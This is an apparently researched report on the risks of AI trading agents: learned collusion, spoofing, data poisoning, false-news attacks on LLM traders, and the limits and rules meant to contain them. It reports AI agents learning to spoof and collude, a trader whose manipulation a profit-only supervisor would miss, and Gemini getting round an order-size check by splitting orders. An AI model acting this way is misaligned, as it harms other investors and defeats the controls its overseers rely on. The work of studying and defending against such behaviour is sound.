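For example, suppose two traders each buy 5,000 shares of a company worth $10.00 a share, and every 100 shares bought or sold move the price by one cent. The two traders pay an average of $10.50 and push the price up to $11.00. Trend followers then buy 15,000 shares, raising the price to $12.50. The two traders sell all their shares at an average of $12.00, making a combined $15,000 and lowering the price to $11.50. The trend followers react to the fall by selling their shares too, which returns the price to $10.00.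 They bought at an average of $11.75 and sold at an average of $10.75, so they lose the same $15,000 that the two traders made.

The scheme is profitable only if trend followers buy enough shares. Arbitrageurs counteract it by selling overpriced shares, although in Dou's model they have limited means. If trend followers bought 2,000 shares in the example and arbitrageurs sold 2,000, the price would stay at $11.00 and the two traders would only break even before costs.

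Coordination can also fail because each trader wants to sell first. At $12.50, the first to sell makes $8,750 and the second $6,250. If both expect this, each may try to sell earlier, and the bubble may never grow. Dou describes a second problem, which is that traders have little means of punishing one who stopped cooperating when no large bubble forms. In the simulations, AI traders overcame both problems with a more elaborate set of price triggers when trend following was strong.

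Goldstein (2026), in slides for an ECB forum, reports that this behaviour made prices more volatile. According to Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee worried that trading bots might learn that volatility is profitable and deliberately cause it.

The victims could include other AI agents. DeepSeek agents in Wang and Saxena's simulated market often sold after prices fell, a predictable reaction that a trader who plans ahead could exploit. Economists disagree about how vulnerable people are to such exploitation. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents can learn how humans respond, while humans may be unable to anticipate the agents. Goldstein's slides mention early theoretical work suggesting that humans may still have the advantage in many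 cases.

### Spoofing traders who read the order book

Spoofing instead exploits traders that treat waiting orders as information. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman, 2017) simulates a market with two kinds of trader. One ignores the order book and relies on its own rough estimate of the asset's value. The other uses recent orders and trades to judge which prices others would accept.

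Without a spoofer, learning from the order book helped traders find good prices and made the market price more accurate. Wang and Wellman then added a spoofer that placed large buy orders just below the best existing bid, where other traders would see them but were unlikely to fill them. This fooled the traders who learned from the book. The market price rose above its proper level, and traders as a group gained less from trading.

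When Wang and Wellman let traders change strategy in response to spoofing, fewer of them used the order book. In most versions of the market, some still did because they gained more from the honest information in it than they lost to spoofing, so the market remained open to manipulation. In a 2021 follow-up with two colleagues, they tested traders who ignored orders at the price levels where a spoofer was likely to place them. These traders were harder to mislead but lost some genuine information.

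### Manipulation found by trial and error

Wang and Wellman programmed their spoofer by hand. David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022) tested whether a trading agent would learn to spoof without being programmed to. Byrd first put a hand-written spoofer into a simulated stock market and trained a second program to recognise its pattern of orders, then replaced the spoofer with a reinforcement-learning trader rewarded only for profit. This trader learned to spoof on its own and settled on spoofing as its best strategy.

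Byrd then used the recogniser to reduce the trader's reward when its orders resembled spoofing. The trader stopped spoofing and still made money, but less than before. This result depends on the other simulated traders reacting to fake orders, since spoofing earns nothing if they don't.

*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2023) simulated a trader whose other investments depended on a benchmark calculated from market trades, which gave it a reason to move prices. The strategies it learned by reinforcement learning did worse in the market itself, but gains on its other investments more than made up for this. A supervisor who looked only at the trader's profits in that market would have missed the motive.

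### How far the models resemble real markets

Dou and colleagues tested two to nine AI traders and found that collusion weakened as the group grew, though when there was little random trading, the decline began only at about four traders. In the earlier example, a third informed trader who joined the two cautious ones would also do best by buying 3,000 shares. The price would rise to $10.90 and each trader would make $900, the same as three competing traders would earn. So one newcomer could remove the benefit of collusion if the other two did not cut their orders. Thousands of firms trade the shares of the largest companies, but only a few may have the same private information about a small company.

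The traders needed between 20 million and 50 billion training periods before their strategies settled, which is between three and 8,500 years at one period per second of US stock market hours. Dou and colleagues answer that firms train such systems in simulated markets first. But a strategy learned that way would carry over to a real market only if the rivals there behaved like the ones in the simulator.

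Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that a newer type of reinforcement learning could reach collusive prices faster, within 50,000 periods, or about two trading days at the same pace. However, punishment made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of simulations. The test had just two sellers and no random changes in demand, which should make cheating easier to detect than in a stock market.

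LLMs may not need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that LLM agents quickly set product prices above the competitive level, and that innocent-looking changes to the prompt affected how high the prices went. LLM traders may not share the learning bias, however. In the fund experiment by Anand and colleagues, a similar bias trapped the Q-learning investors but not the LLMs.

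Conditions in the simulated market are also unusually stable, since the asset's value always comes from the same distribution and no trader enters or leaves. A change of market regime would alter which price moves look suspicious, so traders might start punishing each other when nobody had cheated.

Several researchers think that learned collusion often reflects poor algorithm design. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) found that a form of it disappeared when algorithms explored more carefully or estimated what their other options would have earned. A trading algorithm that made such estimates could detect that a larger order would have earned more, which would tend to correct the learning bias. Dou and colleagues objected in an earlier version of their paper that these estimates require a model of the market, which may be wrong.

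That version also gave every trader the same algorithm and settings, which the researchers say helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. One firm could upgrade its algorithm and take its rivals' profits. The researchers argue that this would start a race that left everyone worse off, and in an extension of their simulation, traders that could choose how carefully to learn often settled on cruder learning. But the simulation included no outside firms, which would have no collusive profits to protect and so less reason to avoid upgrading.

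### Evidence from real markets

There seems to be no published case of AI traders learning to collude in a real financial market. Goldstein says the data for such studies are not readily available. The earlier version of the paper by Dou and colleagues reports that Gary Gensler, then head of the SEC, said high-frequency trading programs were already cooperating without human input, but this is an official's remark, not a measurement.

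The closest evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues found that stations that appeared to adopt pricing software raised their profit margins if they had competitors nearby. In markets with only two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. This is consistent with the programs having learned to avoid competing. But the researchers had to use changes in pricing patterns to infer which stations had the software. Petrol stations can also see each other's prices far more easily than traders can see each other's orders.

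Human dealers have done something similar in finance. In 1994, Christie and Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. So collusion is possible in a large market, at least among a limited group of dealers who publish their quotes.

### The difficulty of proving intent

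Critics dispute whether the simulated traders collude. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a fair objection to the word "collusion", especially for the learning bias, which Dou and colleagues accept may not meet an earlier definition of the term. The label matters less to the investors on the other side of the trades, who lose money whether or not it applies.

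The distinction matters in law, however, because US antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, and these traders have neither. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) argues that pricing algorithms can likewise produce collusive-looking results without understanding collusion or punishment. According to Fortune (2025), regulators have shown interest in Dou and colleagues' work, and the SEC is developing AI tools to detect unusual trading. Such tools could find a suspicious pattern but couldn't show that anyone had planned it.

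Spoofing raises the same problem, because US law includes the intent to cancel in its definition. In the case against Navinder Sarao, authorities could cite messages in which he asked for changes to his trading software. A firm whose trading agent learned to spoof on its own may have no such messages. The firm would find it harder to claim ignorance if it had seen the pattern and left the agent running. European Union rules depend less on intent, since they also prohibit orders that are likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price.

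## Training and adaptation methods meant to withstand change and attack

Developers can try to make a trading system robust by changing how it learns, how it adapts to the market, or when it stays out of the market. These methods usually reduce profit in normal conditions. Researchers have tested most of them against changing markets, but not against attackers who study the defence and look for ways around it.

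### Preparing for the worst distribution

Ordinary training looks for the rule with the lowest expected loss on P, the distribution of the training data. *Distributionally robust optimisation* allows for a different distribution Q in later use:

minimise over θ: max over Q in U of E[ℓ(θ; x, y)], where (x, y) follows Q

Here U is a set of distributions near P. The developer estimates P from past data, chooses a measure of distance between distributions, and sets the maximum distance from P (the radius of U). Training then adjusts the parameters θ to minimize the worst-case loss over U. Because a distribution Q in U can relate x to y differently than P does, the method can prepare a system for concept shift if the shift is small enough to stay within U.

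The bettor whose signal wins 55% of bets in a good regime and 45% in a bad one can apply the same idea by hand. Suppose the bad regime may fill up to 30% of the time. The worst-case win rate is then 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 45% = 52%, and the best stake for that rate is 2 × 0.52 − 1 = 4% of wealth instead of 10%. The average log growth per bet becomes:

| Conditions | 10% stake | 4% stake |
|---|---:|---:|
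| Good regime (55% wins) | +0.50% | +0.32% |
| Worst allowed mix (52% wins) | −0.10% | +0.08% |
| Bad regime (45% wins) | −1.51% | −0.48% |

With the smaller stake, $1,000 grows to about $1,380 after 100 typical bets in the good regime, compared with $1,650 with the larger stake. After 100 in the bad regime, about $620 remains, compared with $220. But even the smaller stake loses money if the bad regime lasts more than about 40% of the time. A bettor who allows for a bad regime 50% of the time has a worst-case win rate of 50% and shouldn't bet at all. Past data can't fully settle how large a set of possibilities to allow for, because the future may differ from the past.

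Sun and Boyd (2018), in *Distributional Robust Kelly Gambling*, worked through a larger example, an invented race with 20 horses. When each outcome's probability could be up to 26% above or below its estimate, a bettor's wealth under ordinary Kelly betting grew by 4.3% a race if the estimates were right and shrank by 2.2% in the worst case. Under robust betting, it grew by 2.2% if the estimates were right and by 0.7% in the worst case.

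For a test on real market data, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty*, trained reinforcement-learning market makers for four US stocks. The programs learned from a statistical model of how prices and orders change from one moment to the next. In robust training, the software generated altered versions of each next moment and gave more weight to those with low rewards. The researchers then tested the programs on data from 2019 and 2020 that they had not used in training. These are the results for 2020, with robustness settings that had given the best Sharpe ratio on separate validation data:

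| Stock | Sharpe ratio: ordinary | Sharpe ratio: robust | Average profit: ordinary | Average profit: robust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Apple | 1.87 | 5.52 | 419 | 207 |
| Tesla | 1.57 | 3.95 | 1,394 | 1,067 |
| McCormick | −0.73 | −0.79 | −669 | −721 |
| Twilio | −0.08 | −0.27 | −74 | −152 |

Robust training made profits much steadier on the two heavily traded stocks, but halved the profit on Apple. It didn't help on the other two, where the market maker had fewer chances to trade. Results also depended heavily on the choice of settings. With settings chosen for profit instead, the robust program earned 468 on Apple and 92 on Twilio.

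This test involved a change in market conditions but no adversary. The researchers had to estimate which of the program's orders would have found a buyer or seller. They based the estimate only on quoted prices, so no better-informed trader could exploit a bad quote.

Robust training can also work for a simpler reason than its theory suggests. Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning*, developed a related method and applied it to a portfolio of US stocks. Their portfolio program also gets a direct reward for spreading its money, so any diversification may not come from the robust training alone. Chen (2026), in *Wasserstein Penalisation as an Endogenous Breadth Constraint in Penalised Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, shows that in one common version, for investors who don't sell short, the robust method simply adds a penalty:

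penalty = √δ × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

Here δ sets the radius, and w₁ to wₙ are the fractions of the portfolio held in each stock. The second factor is 1 if all the money is in one stock and 0.2 if it is spread equally over 25, so a larger radius only strengthens the push to diversify.

On Chinese shares, an ordinary portfolio achieved about five-sixths of the robust portfolio's gain when it was given a limit based on how diversified the robust portfolio had been in the past. The robust portfolio beat an equal split by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a day in one period but trailed it by 0.04 to 0.05 points a day in the next.

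### Training against an opponent

A developer can also train the trader against a second program that learns to make it lose. Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a simulated market. At each step, the market maker chooses how far from the current price to place its buying and selling offers. The rate at which other traders accept an offer is:

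A × e^(−kd)

Here d is the offer's distance from the price, A is the rate at which orders arrive, and k is how quickly trades become less likely as d grows. At every step, the opponent can change A, k and the direction of price drift within fixed ranges, and it earns whatever the market maker loses. With A = 140 and k = 1.5, an offer 0.7 away from the price attracts about 49 trades per simulated session. The same offer attracts about 28 at the harshest values the opponent can choose.

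When the opponent controlled only the drift, it learned to push the price down whenever the market maker held the asset and up whenever it had sold short. The market maker's best response was to keep its holdings close to zero. Spooner and Savani then tested market makers from different kinds of training in a market with fixed conditions:

| Training conditions | Average final wealth | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
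|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 |
| Random | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 |
| Random, with a penalty for large holdings | 64.0 | 6.7 | 9.54 |
| Learning opponent | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 |

Training against the opponent reduced average wealth by about 3% and nearly halved its variability, but a plain penalty for large holdings achieved almost the same result. The benefit also depended on what the opponent controlled. When it controlled only the arrival of orders, the Sharpe ratio was 5.11, no better than with ordinary training. (The Sharpe ratio here is average wealth divided by its standard deviation, so it isn't comparable with the ratio for a year's returns.)

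This opponent could adapt to the market maker during training. Spooner and Savani also froze the trained market maker and let the opponent keep learning, but the opponent found no better strategy. Most defences face a weaker test than this, although the opponent could only choose market conditions within the permitted ranges and couldn't place fake orders or falsify the price feed.

Training against an opponent gave mixed results in a later, more realistic simulator. In *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, Yang and Xu (2026) let trades move the price and temporarily attract more trades. They compared average wealth in the worst 10% of runs in each of 19 markets. Training against an opponent did better than training in random conditions in nine markets and worse in ten. It raised this average from −1.4 to 4.5 in one of the harshest markets but lowered it from 9.4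 to 8.2 in the standard market. However, this opponent was weaker than the original one because it had to fix the conditions at the start of each run and couldn't react to the market maker's holdings.

Yang and Xu then built a version with a memory for the order of recent events and an opponent that controlled more of the market. It beat the earlier method in all 19 markets and beat random training in 18. The random-training program lacked this memory, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the opponent.

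Both studies used only simulated markets. The closest test against false data that used real prices is by Nehemya and colleagues, whose retrained network remained easy to fool.

### Detecting a change and retraining

Robust training fixes a strategy in advance, whereas an adaptive system tries to detect when the market has changed. One common tool is a *hidden Markov model*, which describes the typical returns in each market regime and the probability of switching between regimes. Because the regimes can't be observed directly, the software estimates the probability of each one. After each new return, it accounts for the chance of a switch and then updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule.

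Suppose the bettor thinks there is a 10% chance that the regime is bad. A loss has a probability of 55% in the bad regime and 45% in the good one, so after one loss the chance rises to:

0.1 × 0.55 / (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.45) ≈ 12%

If we ignore further switches, the chance reaches 50% when losses outnumber wins by 11. In the bad regime, that takes about 110 bets on average.

A *change-point test* looks for the moment when the data stopped fitting the old pattern. In a simple version called CUSUM, the bettor keeps a score that rises by one after each loss, falls by one after each win, and never goes below zero. When the score reaches a chosen threshold, the bettor stops. A low threshold detects the change sooner but causes more false alarms:

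| Threshold | Average bets before a false alarm | Average bets before a real change is detected | Typical loss by then, 10% stake | Typical loss by then, 4% stake |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 250 | 61 | 60% | 25% |
| 15 | 910 | 107 | 80% | 40% |
| 20 | 2,800 | 156 | 90% | 53% |

When the signal is weak, detection cannot be both fast and reliable. Robust optimisation complements detection because its smaller stake means much less money is lost during the delay, even though it doesn't shorten the delay.

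*Regime Detection in Latent Factor Models* (2026) handles the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms by combining a detector's expected delay and its probability of a false alarm into one score. *Scale or speed?* (2026) compares detectors, including CUSUM and a hidden Markov model, at similar false-alarm rates, so that a detector can't look fast just by raising constant alarms. *Early Detection of Latent Microstructure Regimes in Limit Order Books* (2026) notes that standard change-point tests react to stress itself and miss the build-up before it.

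Even a good detector may track the wrong change. *When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026) studied a model that ranked up to 100 AI-related US stocks by expected return from 2016 to early 2025. During a 2024 rally in AI shares, the average correlation between the model's 20-day rankings and actual outcomes fell from 0.072 to 0.010.

Sanderink compared how well the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, and a forecasting model's own recent accuracy warned that the model had stopped working. Given one day when the model worked and one when it didn't, the accuracy signal ranked them correctly 72% of the time, compared with 45% for the VIX, slightly worse than chance. The model had stopped working without a market panic. But the accuracy signal is slow, because nobody can score a 20-day forecast until 20 trading days have passed. The test covered real market changes, with no adversary trying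 to trigger or avoid the warning.

Once a detector raises the alarm, the usual response is to retrain on recent data. This gives an adversary an opening, because planted examples count for more when there are fewer genuine ones. Suppose a model estimates how much a small company's shares rise after a certain kind of announcement. It has 200 genuine examples with an average rise of zero, and an attacker creates five fake ones by publishing announcements and buying enough shares to push the price up 8% each time. The estimate becomes:

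5 × 8% / 205 ≈ 0.2%

If the developer keeps only the 20 most recent genuine examples, the estimate becomes 5 × 8% / 25 = 1.6%. The model may now buy after the next fake announcement, and the attacker can sell to it. A short window helps a system adapt to a real change but also makes it easier to poison. An adversary who can set off the detector, for example by making prices briefly volatile, might also choose when the system retrains.

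A developer can reduce this risk by checking new data before training and keeping the old model for comparison. But in a real crisis, the new data will also look suspicious, and verifying it adds to the delay.

### Ensembles and abstention

Another approach is to train several models and compare their forecasts. For example, the system trades if five models' forecasts of a share's return next week all fall between 0.8% and 1.2%, but not if they range from −2% to +3%. Averaging the forecasts cancels some of the models' separate errors, and disagreement can be a sign that a situation is unfamiliar.

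Treating agreement among models as a sign of confidence fails when all the models share an error. If five models read the same fabricated profit warning and all forecast a fall of about 8%, they agree almost perfectly, and the system sells with more confidence than it would in an ordinary week. Voting in agent teams has the same weakness.

*FinAbstain* (2026) describes a forecasting system that measures disagreement between agents and abstains when its uncertainty passes a threshold. The system also draws on *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to set a range that should contain a chosen share of outcomes. For example, if forecasts were wrong by more than 2% on one day in ten, a range of 2% either side of the forecast should contain 90% of future outcomes. The guarantee requires new data to be interchangeable with the old. Regime changes weaken this assumption, as *FinAbstain* acknowledges,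 so the range is least reliable when markets change.

A firm that uses an accuracy signal to decide when to trade might have to give up many trading days. With the threshold Sanderink recommends, the signal kept Sanderink's stock-ranking system out of the market on 47% of days. The model worked on 80% of the days when the system traded. But a simple portfolio based on the 20-day rankings stayed profitable in 2024 even without the signal, so staying out would have meant missing some gains.

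Sanderink also found that the stocks with the most uncertain rankings tended to have the strongest signals, so shrinking every position in proportion to its uncertainty cut the most promising positions most. Reducing only the most uncertain 15% of positions worked better.

A cautious system may never use its forecasts. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) separates making a prediction from getting permission to risk money on it. Its controller took some risk in simulated markets but abstained on real data, because the development data had not shown a stable link between the predictions and profitable trades. Abstaining was probably the right decision, but as a result the real-data test gives little evidence of how well the controller would use a good forecast.

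Abstention can also shift risk to others. *Robust Market Making* (2025) combines training against an opponent with the option to stop offering prices. Stopping may protect one market maker, but if many stop at once, sellers can't find buyers, as happened in the 2010 flash crash.

### LLM traders and changing regimes

Developers have begun to apply these ideas to LLM agents. *EvolveTrade* (2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5-mini with a fixed set of instructions in three one-month periods, each in a different market regime. In every period, the agent calculated the same five measures, including the 20-day return and drawdown, on at least 90% of days. It almost never used other standard measures that might have suited a particular regime. These findings support the case for agents that revise their own instructions after seeing their results. They don't prove that the agent's decisions were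 bad, since the same measures can take very different values in a crash.

Other designs leave the LLMs unchanged and adjust how much influence each has. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) uses a separate regime detector to adjust the weight given to each of several agents. A more direct approach switches between trading strategies, but *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (2026) points out that this makes the quality of the switching signal critical. If the detector misclassifies a crash as a brief dip, the system may switch to the strategy that buys falling shares.

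These designs are meant to handle changing markets, not deliberate deception, and their flexibility could expose them to new attacks. An agent that rewrites its instructions after a run of profitable trades might learn to rely on a source that an attacker is using.

### LLM traders and false news

Wang and Saxena tested several defences in their experiments with fake news. One was to replace GPT-4o-mini with a more capable model, GPT-4o. Fake technical indicators and other structured signals no longer misled the model, but false factual claims still changed its decisions 93% of the time.

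How the agents worked together mattered more. Attacks succeeded 74% of the time against agents that debated as equals, but only 9% of the time against a hierarchical team. In the hierarchical team, the false story still appeared in other agents' reports, and the attack failed only because the trader at the end of the chain did not act on it. A hierarchy may not protect other teams, since Na and colleagues found that false news still misled a team with one central decision agent.

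Wang and Saxena wrote the fake items for these tests in advance and didn't revise them after seeing how a defence responded, so a persistent attacker who adapted might succeed more than 9% of the time. Such an attacker could make sure to include details like a named source or the word "BREAKING". Removing one of these from some false reports cut their success rate from 100% to zero, although the claim stayed the same.

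A system that rejected every urgent report with a named source would also reject much of the real news. Wang and Saxena therefore argue that researchers should compare defences at a fixed false-alarm rate on genuine stories.

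## Limits, halts and source checks outside the model

Better training and filters can prevent some of an AI agent's bad decisions, but not all of them. Ordinary code outside the model can limit the damage from the rest. For example, it can enforce a *hard limit*, a cap on position size or loss that applies no matter what the model decides. The code can reject an order that is too large without checking whether the headline that prompted it is true.

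### One faulty order

Suppose an investor has $60,000 at a broker and moves $5,000 of it into a separate account for an LLM agent. A false story reports that a small company, whose shares trade at $25, has won a huge contract. The agent decides to put $1,000 into the company, which would buy 40 shares, but its order says 4,000. The order and its consequences could meet six controls:

1. *Second-source check*: the agent may act on a story only after an independent source confirms it. Another website has copied this one, and the code wrongly counts the copy as confirmation.
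2. *Order check*: the order would cost $100,000, and the code rejects anything above $1,000. The agent tries again with 40 shares, and this order goes through.
3. *Position limit*: the agent may hold at most $1,000 of any one company, so the code blocks its next attempt to buy.
4. *Halt*: if the price falls unusually fast, the code freezes the agent's new orders for ten minutes. This time, the company denies the story and the price slides too slowly to trigger it.
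5. *Loss limit*: at $21.25, the agent has lost $150, or 3% of its account, and the code stops it from trading. The customer still owns the 40 shares, which end the day at $15, for a total loss of $400.
6. *Separate account*: if every other control had failed, the agent could have lost its $5,000 but not the other $55,000.

The order check alone would not have been enough, because the agent could have bought 4,000 shares in 100 small orders if it had the money. Models sometimes find such workarounds, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in one of Nof1's tests.

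A separate account protects the rest of the customer's money only if the agent can't borrow or sell short. In *TradeTrap*, an agent with a false record of its holdings built up positions worth more than six times its account. A position limit that relied on the same record would not have helped. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend that limits use the broker's own data instead of anything the LLM has read or written.

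Suggested safeguards also include fixed rules, such as never putting more than 2% of a portfolio into a new position and never placing market orders after hours. Large or urgent orders would need a second approval. In a team, analysts could read data but only the trader could send orders, so someone who misled an analyst would not gain direct access to the account.

Source checks are harder to write as fixed rules. Code can easily record which outlet published a story and when, but the hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press release service. Wang and Saxena think a check of the source's name alone would probably have accepted all of them. Code also has to distinguish an independent report from a copy of an earlier one, and waiting for confirmation delays trades on true news.

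### What published designs leave out

Wang and Saxena developed a rating framework called FARSIGHT to find out how many published trading agents include such controls. They began with 127 papers and kept the 15 that described a trading system in enough detail to assess. Two human experts used a checklist to give each design full, partial or no credit on nine measures. Four covered market stress, and five covered security against false information, prompt injection, tool misuse, corrupted memory and hijacked agents that harm others.

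No design received full credit on any of the measures most relevant here:

| Measure | Designs with partial credit | Designs with no credit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early warning of a crash | 5 | 10 |
| Fast reaction to a shock | 3 | 12 |
| Containing losses | 6 | 9 |
| Recovery after a crash | 7 | 8 |
| Checking information sources | 8 | 7 |

No paper earned full credit for fast reaction, which required a way to stop trading without waiting for the LLM. TradingAgents has a risk team that can overrule a trade, but the team works by discussion, and the released version takes more than four minutes to reach a decision. No paper earned full credit for source checks either, because none described both a record of where information came from and confirmation by a second source.

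"No credit" means a paper gave no evidence of a control, though a running system might still have it. The ratings also involve some judgement. When Wang and Saxena had an LLM rate the designs separately, it disagreed with the experts on 53% of individual judgements. They conclude that the task still needs human experts, but the checklist may also leave more room for interpretation than they say.

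Wang and Saxena also checked the code for the seven of the 15 designs that have released it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 searched each release three times for every control and cited the lines it relied on, while a simpler program looked for commands that send orders or run other code. Claude's three runs gave the same rating in 56 of 63 cases. Claude had already seen the papers' ratings, which may have made it more likely to agree with them.

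Even so, the ratings of the code matched those of the papers in only 39 of 63 cases. The code scored better in 21 cases and worse in three. Ten of the better scores are due to the fact that none of the releases can send an order to a broker, so a hijacked agent can do less harm. All three worse scores were for QuantAgent, whose paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss that the released code doesn't contain. FinMem's code includes the cautious mode its paper describes, but the released version never switches it on.

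None of the seven releases enforces a stop-loss, position cap or drawdown limit outside the LLM. TradingAgents has a stop-loss field, but it is only a number the model writes in its report. FinAgent's code contains a strategy with a stop-loss, but the program never calls it.

The ContestTrade and FinRobot releases also run model-written code directly on the user's computer. A malicious headline might lead the model to write code that changes a limit stored on the same machine. A limit on the broker's servers would be much harder to tamper with.

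These releases are research prototypes that produce decisions or run backtests, so the audit doesn't show that regulated trading firms lack limits. The risk comes when someone connects a downloaded prototype to a brokerage account, because that person would have to add the missing limits or rely on the broker's.

### What trading rules require

In the US, brokers with direct access to an exchange must check orders under the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 and later used to fine Knight Capital. They must block orders that would take a customer past a preset credit limit, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that these checks apply whether a person or a computer generates the order, so orders from LLM agents aren't exempt. In general, only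 the broker can adjust the limits during the day, so an agent couldn't raise its own.

The rule is meant to protect brokers and markets, not to save customers from bad investments. An agent that puts its whole $5,000 into one worthless company may never come near a credit limit. The rule also doesn't cover futures, so it would not have applied to the large order that helped set off the flash crash of May 2010.

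Brokers choose their own limits, though they must be able to justify them. A broker can have the required control and still get little protection from it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a 2022 summary by the brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports that examiners found some firms with unreasonable limits and others that relied on vendors' tools without understanding how they worked.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2016) goes into more detail on how firms build and test trading algorithms. A firm must test an algorithm away from its live systems and be able to switch it off in stressed markets. Before using the algorithm, the firm must set limits on the number of securities, the size and number of orders, the positions and the number of trading venues. A firm that buys its trading software remains fully responsible for following the rules.

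The standard also requires a "kill functionality", which the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), describes as the ability to withdraw any or all of a firm's outstanding orders immediately, for example when an algorithm goes wrong. This works well for an algorithm with thousands of orders waiting on an exchange, but it would do less for an LLM agent that uses market orders, because these usually trade at once and leave nothing to withdraw. To contain such an agent, the firm must also block its new orders.

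US exchanges also apply a control called Limit Up-Limit Down to everyone who trades a share. Wang and Saxena based their simulated exchange pause on the version for large companies, which keeps prices within 5% of their five-minute average. Most smaller companies have wider limits.

Because the average moves with the price, a slower fall can avoid the pause. If a share drops from $100 to $94 within a few seconds, the average is still about $100, so the price hits the lower limit of $95. If it falls steadily to $94 over four minutes, the average is $97.60 and the limit is $92.72, so trading continues. The simulated agents' sales after the fake headline avoided the pause this way.

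### Who must control a customer's agent

When a retail customer trades through an agent, the order's route determines which broker is responsible under the Market Access Rule. If the customer's broker is a member of the exchange and sends the order there itself, that broker must apply the checks. If the order reaches the exchange only through a second broker, the SEC's staff say the rule applies to the second broker. For the credit limit, the second broker's "customer" is then the first broker, not the investor.

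Suppose a retail broker sends orders from 10,000 customers' agents through a larger firm, which sets a single credit limit of $50 million for the broker. This limit could stop a fault that affected every agent at once, but not one agent that emptied its customer's account. The retail broker can better set a limit for each agent because it can see the individual accounts.

The EU standard covers a similar arrangement, called direct access, in which a client sends orders to a trading venue using a firm's trading code. The firm remains responsible for those trades, even if only the client uses algorithms. But an ordinary brokerage app may not count as direct access, since its orders usually pass through the broker's systems first. So the standard doesn't make clear who must control a retail customer's agent.

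In the US, FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026) says that its rules are meant to be technology neutral and still apply when brokers use generative AI. But with a connected agent, the customer is using the AI. In a letter to the SEC signed by seven House Democrats, Foster and Sherman (2026) point out that brokers deny in their disclosures that they control, supervise, monitor or audit these agents. They ask whether a broker's duties change when a customer chooses to use one, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser.

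### Where supervisors stand

In their letter of 23 June, Foster and Sherman asked 13 questions, including whether the SEC had required or recommended trade approvals, transaction logs, and limits on funding, positions and order sizes. They also asked whether it had assessed the risk of agents acting on manipulated information or prompt injections. They requested answers by 31 July. The blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by 13 August, though it noted that the SEC had spoken about AI agents in finance elsewhere. No reply seems to have been published since.

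The Bank of England has focused more on the market as a whole. In *Agents of change*, a speech of 30 June, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She presented this as a question for research, not a proposed rule. She also doubted that people could realistically approve every action an agent takes, and said more sophisticated ways of assigning responsibility might be needed.

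A week later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the immediate danger as limited. The evidence so far suggests that trading firms use AI systems with more autonomy mainly for research, coding and surveillance, rather than to trade independently. The Bank thinks this could change if such systems start to beat traditional models in tests. It asked whether regulators could detect many agents acting alike and intervene in time, a question its simulation project with the BIS is meant to help answer.

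US guidance for brokers became more specific on 7 December, when FINRA published its oversight report for 2027. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) lists suggested safeguards that include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. The suggestions cover agents that firms use in their own business. A broker that followed the last one strictly could use an agent to research trades but not to place them, while its customers' own agents might be trading through the same broker.

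FINRA also said that 25% of its member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. That figure doesn't show how many firms use agents or can shut them down. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, in which 72% of US banks lacked "AI-model kill switches or failure-reporting protocols". The survey result combines two controls and covers banks' AI models in general, so it is a poor estimate of how many trading agents lack a kill switch.

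### The case against halts

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, badly chosen limits reduced ordinary trading more than automatic halts did, although the most common objection to halts is that they interrupt normal trading. The fast halt and hard limits together reduced 400 Gemini agents' trading in a calm hour from 9.8% of their holdings to 4.1%. The main cause was a position limit of 300 shares, which the agents already held, so they couldn't buy more. With a limit of 600 shares, their trading returned to 9.8%, even with the halts in place.

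A halt can also stop an agent from limiting a real loss. In the earlier example, selling at $21.25 would have cost the customer $150, while stopping the agent and keeping the shares cost $400. A stop-loss order may therefore be the better choice for one investor in a liquid market, but it can be disastrous when hundreds of agents use one in the same thinly traded share, as it was in Wang and Saxena's market. A broker could compromise by stopping the agent and asking the customer whether to sell, although this helps only if the customer answers quickly.

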